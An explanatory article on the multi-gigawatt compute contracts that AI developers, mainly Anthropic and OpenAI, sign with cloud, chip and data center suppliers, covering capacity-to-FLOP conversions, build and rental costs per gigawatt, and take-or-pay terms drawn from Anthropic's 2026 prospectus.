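# Gigawatt-scale compute contracts between AI developers and cloud providers

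## What compute deals are and how they grew to gigawatts

A compute deal is a contract in which a company that trains artificial intelligence models secures computing capacity for years ahead, often before that capacity exists. The buyers are model developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most sellers are cloud companies, though chip makers and owners of data center sites now sign such contracts too. The sums have grown quickly since 2019, when an early deal between Microsoft and OpenAI came with a $1 billion investment. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

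Much of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2. OpenAI has so far filed its prospectus only confidentially, so the main evidence on its deals is announcements and press reports.

Press reports often don't distinguish between announced, contracted and operating capacity. Announced capacity is what a company has named in a public statement. Contracted capacity is covered by a signed obligation, and operating capacity has power and is running. A site can take years to go from announced to operating, and some never start operating.

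### Chips, data centers and gigawatts

"Compute" is the industry's term for the specialised chips, data centers and power that a developer needs to train models and run them for customers, as Hindustan Times explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The chips are accelerators, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google has its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. A data center houses the chips and the networking, cooling and electrical equipment they need.

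The unit of the work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. The total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × running time in seconds

Doubling the chips while holding the rest fixed doubles the run, and so does training for twice as long.

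In training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which can occupy many linked chips for months. Inference is running the trained model to answer customers, help the developer's own staff or generate data for more training. Models read and write in tokens, small units of text, code or images, and many customers pay by the token. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so a developer that is short of capacity has to choose between serving customers and doing research.

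A gigawatt is one billion watts, and it measures how much electricity a site can draw. It doesn't convert to FLOP at a fixed rate, because newer chips generally do more arithmetic per watt, but developers still plan in gigawatts. OpenAI forecasts its demand for data centers by the electricity they will consume, according to *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, a late-2025 article that puts the cost of building each gigawatt at around $50 billion.

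There are practical reasons to measure compute deals in gigawatts. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a chip count would combine different kinds of hardware. Buildings also outlast the chips inside them, and a developer may reserve a site before deciding which chips to install. Power is also scarce. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that there was "a huge shortage of the power and labor" needed to meet demand for AI, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried that November.

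The usual comparison with homes gives only a rough sense of scale. The Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) says a gigawatt can power about 350,000 homes, while the ratio used by The Indian Express implies about 700,000.

### Who sells what to whom

| Party | Examples | What it sells | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Use of its models, by subscription or by the token | Businesses and consumers |
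| Hyperscaler | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Computing in its own data centers, by rental | Companies of all kinds, including model developers |
| Neocloud | CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale, Fluidstack | Mainly rented accelerators | Model developers and hyperscalers |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Accelerators, for sale or lease | Clouds and, increasingly, model developers |
| Site developer | TeraWulf, Hut 8, Crusoe | Land, buildings and access to power | Clouds and model developers |
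| Utility | The local electricity company | Electricity and a connection to the grid | Whoever runs the site |

Many of these companies belong in more than one row. Google rents out data centers, designs the TPU, owns a stake in Anthropic, resells Claude and trains rival models of its own. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

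Several of the site developers used to mine cryptocurrency, which also needs cheap power in bulk. They already had land and electricity from mining when Amazon and Microsoft had more orders than they could fill, so these developers can often bring capacity online sooner.

New data centers can require grid connections, network upgrades and extra power plants. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that connect its data centers, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

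### Four kinds of deal

The simplest arrangement is to rent cloud capacity. The supplier provides and runs the building, power and chips, and the developer brings its software. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London neocloud, $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts at a campus in West Virginia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*, which cites Bloomberg. Nscale will fit the site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and plans to start operations late in 2027. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the same site in March but then dropped out.

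A developer can also buy or lease chips directly. Anthropic has five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, at a total rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. It also has an AMD supply agreement that it expects to exceed $20 billion, with the first capacity due in 2027. Both figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

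A developer can house its chips in a leased building with power already connected, which the trade calls a powered shell. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, describes an arrangement in which the Australian financial group Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC own and fund new American data centers while Anthropic pays rent. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts the going rate for a powered shell at about $2 million per megawatt a year, against about $16 million in recent deals for fully equipped cloud capacity. The gap shows that most of the money in a cloud contract pays for what is inside the building, including the chips, which the tenant of a powered shell still has to get separately.

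Finally, a company can build its own site and own the equipment in it. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, did this with its Colossus clusters, where it trains its own models. Between May and October 2026, SpaceX also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity to Anthropic through 2029, on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns.

Anthropic's newest approach, Anthropic Direct, is harder to classify. Forlini describes it as essentially setting up its own data centers, but Anthropic's partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the facilities, so it is closer to leasing both chips and buildings. Anthropic's accounts support that reading. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet started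 came to about $321.4 billion at the end of June.

### Reserving capacity before demand is known

Anthropic arranges most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, because a data center takes a year or two to build. A developer's sales may or may not multiply several times over in that period. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this problem a "cone of uncertainty", meaning that the range of possible demand widens the further ahead one looks.

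He used his own company, Anthropic, as the example. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025, and he did not know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. Yet Anthropic already had to decide how much computing it would need in 2027. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* summarises his argument that a company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and risks bankruptcy if it buys too much.

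In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At a ratio of about two to one, a developer that expects $50 billion of revenue would reserve $25 billion of capacity, which it must pay for regardless of how much revenue it receives. If it receives only $20 billion, the compute bill alone exceeds revenue by $5 billion. If the developer instead plans for $20 billion of revenue and reserves $10 billion of capacity, it can pay its suppliers in either case. But if customers want $50 billion worth of service, it has to turn most of them away, raise prices or take chips from its researchers.

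The last of these can do harm that doesn't show up in the year's accounts, because a developer that leaves its research short of compute to serve today's customers may have a weaker model to sell next year. Buying extra capacity at short notice is at best a partial remedy, since Anthropic says it usually costs more per unit.

How much capacity a company should buy depends on when revenue will arrive as well as on how soon the technology will. In February 2026, Amodei thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data center might be only a year or two away, but he was much less sure how soon the trillions in revenue would follow. He thought it could take one year, two, or at a stretch five. If a company bought capacity for the early date and the revenue came late, the result could be "ruinous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

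Anthropic's first mistake was to buy too little compute. Its coding tool, Claude Code, became a hit in 2025, and the company had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 reached $33.24 billion, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, the top of Amodei's range. He may well have meant an annualised rate, since Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion. The annualised rate for the third quarter of 2026 was already about $68 billion.

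One way to handle uncertain demand is to commit to buildings before chips. Anthropic describes its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". On 22V Research's prices, a powered building, which has the long lead time, costs about an eighth as much per year as fully equipped capacity. A developer can therefore reserve more buildings than it is sure to need and buy the chips when it knows more about demand. This reduces the risk only partly, because some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

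### From cloud credits to gigawatts

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The investment rose to $13 billion over the following years. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on the two companies' cloud services. In these early deals the cloud provider financed a young customer and got back part of its money as sales.

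President Trump announced a much larger project, Stargate, at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank aimed to spend $500 billion over four years on 20 data centers. Oracle was to supply the hardware and software infrastructure, SoftBank was to secure the financing, and OpenAI was to receive the computing power. Microsoft, Nvidia, Crusoe and MGX, an Emirati investment fund, also took part. OpenAI had a practical reason to join, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained in October 2024 that a lack of processing power was delaying its products.

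The first multi-gigawatt contract followed in mid-2025. OpenAI and Oracle planned 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, for which OpenAI would pay a reported $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Their site in Abilene, Texas, which was to draw 1.2 gigawatts when complete, served as the proof of concept. By that autumn OpenAI planned 20 gigawatts worldwide, most of it not yet built. Altman expected that someone in the industry would "lose a phenomenal amount of money."

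Anthropic followed later, announcing a deal with Google in October 2025 for up to one million TPUs, which it expected to bring "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026. Six weeks later, at the DealBook Summit, Amodei suggested that some AI companies were taking on too much risk (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*, 2025). Demand for Claude then exceeded supply, and Anthropic made a rapid series of compute purchases too.

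In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, with the TPU capacity arriving from 2027, according to the investment site InterCapital. In May it signed a contract with SpaceX worth up to $45 billion, which later additions raised to $120.5 billion. It also signed contracts worth more than $40 billion each with Fluidstack, Lambda, Nscale and Microsoft. Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases, rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later.

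The $895.4 billion total in the amended prospectus is broader because it counts leases as well as purchases and runs to 2045, but it omits another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements without a fixed dollar commitment, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out. Strong revenue in 2026 makes the early part of that spending look less reckless than it would have a year before, but it is much weaker evidence about the spending in the 2030s.

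Anthropic can use far less capacity today. Two people familiar with its plans told the New York Times that they expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts during 2026 and that it aimed to double that in 2027. To reach those levels, it has sought smaller sites, first of 200 megawatts and then of as little as 50, supplemented by batteries and natural gas.

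## What one gigawatt buys in chips, money and computation

The 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic expected to have during 2026 could mean the power its sites can draw, the power that reaches the computers, or the rated power of the accelerators alone. Companies often don't specify which they mean in announcements, and the largest of the three can be more than twice the smallest.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculated how much power a data center needs for each watt its GPUs can draw. Its figures are for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Vera Rubin. The servers need 1.53 watts per watt of GPU power, because they also contain ordinary processors, storage and internal links. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another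 1.4. The total is 2.44 watts per watt of GPU power, so a one-gigawatt site can support about 410 megawatts of GPUs.

The 1.4 in that chain is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power drawn by the whole site ÷ power drawn by the computers and their network

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached the computers. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. When Epoch estimates the size of a site, it assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other operators. It uses these higher values because cooling takes more power on hot days, and a site needs enough power for the hour when it draws the most.

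In a less favourable example from Nvidia, 20 of every 100 megawatts from the grid go to facility overhead and 10 are lost in the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Failures, restarts and pauses to save progress waste another 10, which leaves 60 for AI work. The last 10 megawatts lost represent lost time, so they should be counted in the chips' utilisation, not in PUE.

### From watts to chips and operations

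The number of accelerators a site can run follows from its power:

N = P / (PUE × p)

N is the number of accelerators, P is site power in watts, and p is the power per accelerator, including its share of the server and the network. The computation they deliver is then:

R = N × F × u

R is operations per second, F is the peak speed of one accelerator, and u is the fraction of that peak that the developer achieves.

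Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia tells designers to plan for up to 227 kilowatts per rack, or 3.15 kilowatts per GPU. Adding Epoch's 14 percent for the network outside the rack gives p = 3.59 kilowatts. At a PUE of 1.2, each GPU accounts for 4.31 kilowatts of the site's power, so one gigawatt supports about 232,000 GPUs. According to Nvidia's specifications, each GPU has a peak speed of 17.5 petaFLOP per second (17.5 × 10¹⁵) in 8-bit arithmetic.

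The power figure for Google's TPUs is less clear. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) describes a pod, a group of linked chips, with 9,216 of its seventh-generation TPUs "spanning nearly 10 MW", or about 1.09 kilowatts per chip. If the 10 megawatts include servers and network, a one-gigawatt site holds 768,000 chips. If they cover only the chips, Epoch's combined overhead of 1.74 cuts the count to about 441,000. The lower count may be more accurate, since Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell, according to xpu.pub, a site about AI processors.

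The fraction u is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reproduces a model in which communication takes 20 to 50 percent of the time needed to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. It puts u at 40 to 70 percent for training leading models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40 percent, the value used in the table below.

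| One gigawatt of site power, PUE 1.2 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Google Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 232,000 | 441,000 to 768,000 |
| Peak speed of each, 8-bit (FLOP per second) | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Peak speed of the site, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.0 to 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| The same at 40% utilisation | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Peak speed of the site, 16-bit | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 1.0 to 1.8 × 10²¹ |

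A gigawatt can power two or three times as many TPUs as Rubin GPUs, but each Rubin GPU is almost four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

The last row matters because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. In 16-bit arithmetic a Rubin GPU reaches only 4 petaFLOP per second, and the TPU site is level or ahead. (The TPU's 16-bit speed, half its 8-bit speed, comes from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.) Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP per second for the same GPU in 4-bit inference, more than twelve times as fast, but that figure also counts a shortcut for skipping zeros. Epoch believes that most leading developers now train in 8 bits without the shortcut, so the 8-bit rows give the fairest comparison for training.

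Nvidia's own count is much higher, at 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Nvidia assumes that software caps the power of individual chips and moves spare power between racks. In one inference test, this method let Nvidia reserve 101 kilowatts per Rubin rack instead of 136 without losing output. Nvidia also gives a matching figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt, for a scenario that adds the assumptions of inference work and a PUE of 1.1, and it was still testing Vera Rubin when it published that figure. Training leaves less power to spare, so a gigawatt used mainly for training should support closer to 232,000 GPUs.

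An independent figure supports the lower count. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, expects a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site to hold up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about 256,000 GPUs, close to the formula's result at a PUE of 1.1.

### What a gigawatt costs to build

Published estimates range from about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, but they often measure different things. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, made up of $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The same model gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, because the computers don't use all of the site's power. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing that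 by 1.14 to include the rest of the network gives about $38 billion, so costs had not fallen between the two estimates.

Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated that a one-gigawatt site with GB200 racks would cost $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It put the cost per rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Those figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 169 kilowatts per rack. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so Bernstein was apparently counting power for the whole site. Foxconn estimated $47 billion for a site with Vera Rubin racks, at about $9.1 million per rack.

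| Estimate | Total per gigawatt | Gigawatt of | Computers and network | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, any chip | $38 billion | Computer power | $26 billion | $12 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion | Site power (implied) | about $20 billion | about $15 billion |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $47 billion | Site power (implied) | about $32 billion | about $15 billion |

The last two rows differ by $12 billion, nearly all of it from the price of the racks. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost about $15 billion in both. The more expensive site costs a third more than Bernstein's GB200 site but has about twice the peak 8-bit speed, so it costs less per operation.

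Newer hardware probably also explains the top of the range. Nvidia estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, compared with OpenAI's roughly $50 billion, and Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating later GPUs with more expensive racks. Broadcom and AMD gave figures of only $15 billion to $20 billion, but these covered just the spending that chip suppliers could hope to win.

The cost is harder to break down further. Van Berkel lists cooling, electrical equipment and networking separately, but even the low ends of his percentages add up to more than 100, and he assigns only 35 to 40 percent of the total to computing hardware, while Epoch and Foxconn assign about two thirds. His proportions are still a rough guide within each of the two parts of Epoch's total. Used that way, they divide the $38 billion into about $24 billion for servers and the chips in them, $2 billion for networking,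 just under $6 billion for electrical equipment, a little under $3 billion for cooling, and about $3.5 billion for land and buildings.

When Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a gigawatt data center, it assumed that all the electricity came from the grid. A developer that installs its own gas turbines because the grid connection is late would have to add their cost to that estimate.

### What a gigawatt costs to rent

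Dividing a contract's value by its gigawatts and its years gives a rent per gigawatt-year, which allows a comparison between deals of different sizes. Anthropic's deal with Nscale works out as follows:

$45 billion ÷ (0.46 gigawatts × 6 years) = $16.3 billion per gigawatt-year

That agrees with the roughly $16 million per megawatt that 22V Research found in recent deals for fully equipped capacity. If the 460 megawatts are site power, the price per GPU is about $8 an hour.

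OpenAI's contract with Oracle was worth a reported $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over about five years, or $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year. Earlier reports of $30 billion a year would put it at $6.7 billion. Both prices are for cloud capacity, so they include the chips as well as the building, unlike the roughly $2 billion for a powered shell. The public figures don't show whether either price includes electricity. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, wrote that the terms come from unnamed sources and that Nscale wouldn't confirm them.

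The $3 billion gap between the Nscale and Oracle figures may be smaller than it looks. If Nscale's 460 megawatts cover only the computers and Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts cover the whole site, converting Nscale's figure to site power at a PUE of 1.2 lowers it to $13.6 billion, almost the same as Oracle's. The chips could also explain the difference, since Nscale will install Vera Rubin systems throughout.

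Electricity is a small part of the cost on any estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about $0.6 billion a year for a gigawatt of computers, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that runs at 71 percent of capacity on average. Foxconn's figure is $1.3 billion.

The computers are much more expensive, and their yearly cost depends on how long they last. Epoch counts 24 percent of their price as a cost each year, which spreads the price over their working life and includes a return for investors. For buildings, which last longer, it counts 13 percent. Including electricity and smaller items such as staff, a gigawatt of GB200 systems costs a hyperscaler about $8.5 billion a year. That total would be about $13 billion if the computers lasted only three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

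The same charges can be applied to Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin:

0.24 × $32.4 billion + 0.13 × $14.6 billion + $1.3 billion for electricity ≈ $11 billion a year

Nscale's rent is therefore about $5 billion per gigawatt-year above this rough cost. That difference has to cover staff, the higher interest that a young company usually pays, and any profit. At $6.7 billion, Oracle would be renting out equipped capacity for less than Epoch's estimate of a hyperscaler's cost, so the $300 billion figure is the more plausible of the two.

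### Why a gigawatt delivered in 2028 computes more

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, power by 2.0 and hardware cost by 1.9. Most of the increase in speed therefore came from using more power, and the rest from more computation per watt.

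The researchers estimate that speed per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 a year. That compounds to 1.8 over two years, so a gigawatt delivered in 2028 would compute about 80 percent more than one delivered in 2026. Dividing 2.5 by 2.0 gives a slower rate of 1.25 a year, or 1.56 over two years. The two rates differ because the researchers fitted each trend separately. The slower rate is at the bottom of their 90 percent confidence range for efficiency.

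Almost all of this improvement came from new chips. Better cooling and power distribution added less than 5 percent a year, and they can't add much more once PUE is close to 1.0. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. That reduction would leave about 14 percent more of a site's power for computers, but a site can make that gain only once.

Recent chips seem to be improving at least as fast as the trend. Rubin's 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times that of GB200, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, while the maximum power of a 72-GPU rack has risen from about 120 to 227 kilowatts, so speed per watt has improved about 1.85 times in one generation. Google claims twice the performance per watt for Ironwood over its predecessor, Trillium, and *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims up to twice as much again for the next training chip, TPU 8t. A pod of TPU 8t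 chips reaches 121 exaFLOP (121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) per second against Ironwood's 42.5, but the two figures aren't comparable. The TPU 8t figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, while Ironwood's is for 8-bit.

Some of these gains come from using fewer bits, which the 16-bit trend leaves out. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 Nvidia chips and drew about 300 megawatts. Scaled up to a gigawatt, it would have reached 0.67 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.3 × 10²¹ in 8-bit. The Vera Rubin site in the table above is about three times as fast in 8-bit but only 1.4 times as fast in 16-bit. A developer that already trains in 8-bit has already gained from the switch from 16-bit, and would have to make training work in 4-bit to get another such gain. Nvidia lists 35 petaFLOP per second for 4-bit training on Rubin, twice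 the 8-bit speed.

The total capacity of the largest sites has been growing faster than Pilz and colleagues found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record capacity for a single data center had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

The improvement in computation per watt gives developers another reason to reserve buildings before chips. A contract for Vera Rubin capacity fixes the computation per megawatt for as long as those chips stay in place. Replacing them in an older building isn't simple, because a rack that draws nearly twice as much power needs new wiring and cooling.

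## What the contracts oblige a developer to pay

A rent per gigawatt-year assumes that the developer takes all the capacity for the full term, but whether the developer must do so depends on the contract. The headline sum may be a minimum the developer owes regardless, a maximum it pays only if the supplier delivers everything and neither side leaves early, or an estimate for a contract that sets no fixed amount.

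Anthropic's prospectus, amended for the second time on November 10, 2026, describes contracts of all three kinds. The company has since completed its offering at $83 a share, and the shares began trading on November 19, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The table below lists the main contracts, with the latest sum for each. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

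| Supplier | Sum | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion ($114.5 billion at first filing) | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | For breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
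| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | For capacity that Nscale delivers too late |
| Lambda | Up to $41.3 billion | 2034 | Not reported |
| Fluidstack | More than $40 billion | Not reported | Not reported |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out most of the exit terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended Google figure and dates the end of the Microsoft contract to June 2033, a month later than Zinner does. *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026) gives the Nscale and Lambda dates.

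### Minimum spend and true-up

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, which means that Anthropic owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. In the Google and Amazon contracts, a payment called a true-up enforces the minimum:

true-up = agreed minimum − actual spending (zero if spending exceeds the minimum)

If Anthropic has used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it owes Amazon a $30 billion true-up for capacity it never used. If it has used $150 billion, it owes no true-up. Mint points out that Anthropic can't escape the commitment by cutting its cloud usage. Zinner mentions "certain adjustments and exceptions" to the true-up, but press accounts of the filing don't explain them. The accounts also give only one total for each term, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic would have to pay right after a slow year or could catch up later.

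Under a true-up, if weak demand leads Anthropic to expect to miss a minimum, further use of that supplier's chips costs it nothing extra until it reaches the minimum. It would do better to use the chips for research, or to cut the price of its models, than to leave the chips idle. Its computing therefore doesn't have to fall when its revenue does, at least while it can still pay.

The minimum can also be much smaller than the cost of the capacity in the announcement. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, and the contract runs for ten years:

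$110 billion ÷ (5 gigawatts × 10 years) = $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year

Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. If it used all 5 gigawatts throughout and paid only the minimum, the price would be $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year. That is close to the going rate for a powered shell and about a sixth of the $13.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle for equipped capacity. Amazon's Trainium chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, but probably not by that much, so Anthropic would probably pay several times the minimum if it took all 5 gigawatts. At Oracle's price, $110 billion would rent only about 0.8 gigawatts for ten years.

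### Delivery milestones and the start of payment

Google's term began in April 2026, Amazon's in May and Microsoft's in November. But as Sean notes, the minimums become revenue only as each supplier builds, powers and hands over the capacity, so large contracts often divide a project into tranches, blocks of capacity each with its own delivery date.

Nscale, which filed a prospectus for a share offering on November 12, has published more detail than most providers. Its contract with Anthropic has four tranches, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*, an account of the prospectus. The service period for each tranche starts when Anthropic accepts that tranche, so the arrival of the first servers in West Virginia doesn't start the period for the whole campus. Anthropic can also extend each period.

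SpaceXAI's capacity also arrives in stages. Anthropic pays "different fees during capacity ramping periods" and about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the passage.

Suppliers bear much of the cost of missing a delivery date. Nscale faces penalties if it delivers late. An industry-wide shortage of GPU systems can excuse some delays, but only if Nscale placed binding orders within the period set in the contract. Nscale therefore ordered equipment before it had all the money to pay for it, and it can no longer postpone, reduce or cancel some of those orders on its own.

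Nscale expects the first building and its electrical infrastructure to cost $10 billion to $10.5 billion. It expects the campus's GPUs and other computing equipment to cost another $21 billion to $22 billion. By the end of September it had spent about $1 billion on the building and power. When it filed the prospectus, it had no binding commitments for the financing that its agreements with Anthropic require. Whether Anthropic ever owes the $44.6 billion therefore depends partly on Nscale raising roughly $30 billion.

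### Ending a contract

A developer can usually leave a take-or-pay contract only for an uncured material breach, meaning the supplier has broken an important term and hasn't put it right. A fall in the developer's own demand doesn't count. Likewise, neither side can end Broadcom's equipment leases except in a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus.

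Anthropic can also cancel any tranche of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This right may matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It isn't clear whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic.

Anthropic may similarly be able to end its contract with Nscale without liability if Nscale misses its deadlines, even because of supply chain delays, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). Such a right is more useful if chip rental prices have fallen by the time a tranche is late, because Anthropic can then drop the tranche and rent elsewhere for less. If chips are still scarce, it will probably prefer to wait.

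Termination on notice doesn't require any failure by the supplier. Anthropic can't cancel its SpaceXAI agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. If it can give notice only after those periods end, its last payments would fall around the end of June. It would have paid $21.7 billion for the seven months from December to June, at $3.1 billion a month, plus whatever it paid while the capacity was arriving. It could avoid most of the remaining $120.5 billion.

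But SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, and Anthropic would then have only three months to replace capacity that it normally arranges at least a year ahead. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice and at higher prices, according to Infobae.

Some contracts also let the developer add capacity. On September 29, Anthropic used a right to negotiate for a second building at Nscale's campus, which gave the companies 60 days to agree terms in good faith. If they sign, Anthropic has 15 working days to ask for a third building, which would start another 60 days of talks. These rights are closer to options in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic doesn't have to pay for the buildings unless it signs.

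### The 3.5-gigawatt TPU deal

In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. The companies disclosed no price, and InterCapital gives the term as 2027 to 2031. The table has no single entry for this capacity, but three arrangements in Anthropic's filing could cover some of it: the Broadcom leases, the Google minimum, and a further purchase of TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

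The Broadcom leases seem the best match. Deliveries under a $63 billion financing for some of the leased equipment should begin in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), and the price is also about right:

$161.2 billion ÷ (3.5 gigawatts × 5 years) = $9.2 billion per gigawatt-year

A lease for chips should cost less than equipped cloud capacity, because the tenant still needs a building and power. Adding $2 billion for a powered shell brings the total to about $11 billion, while the Oracle and Nscale deals come to $13 billion to $16 billion. Google may provide the buildings, since Sean describes its contract as a hosting deal. The comparison is only a consistency check, and it assumes the leases cover 3.5 gigawatts.

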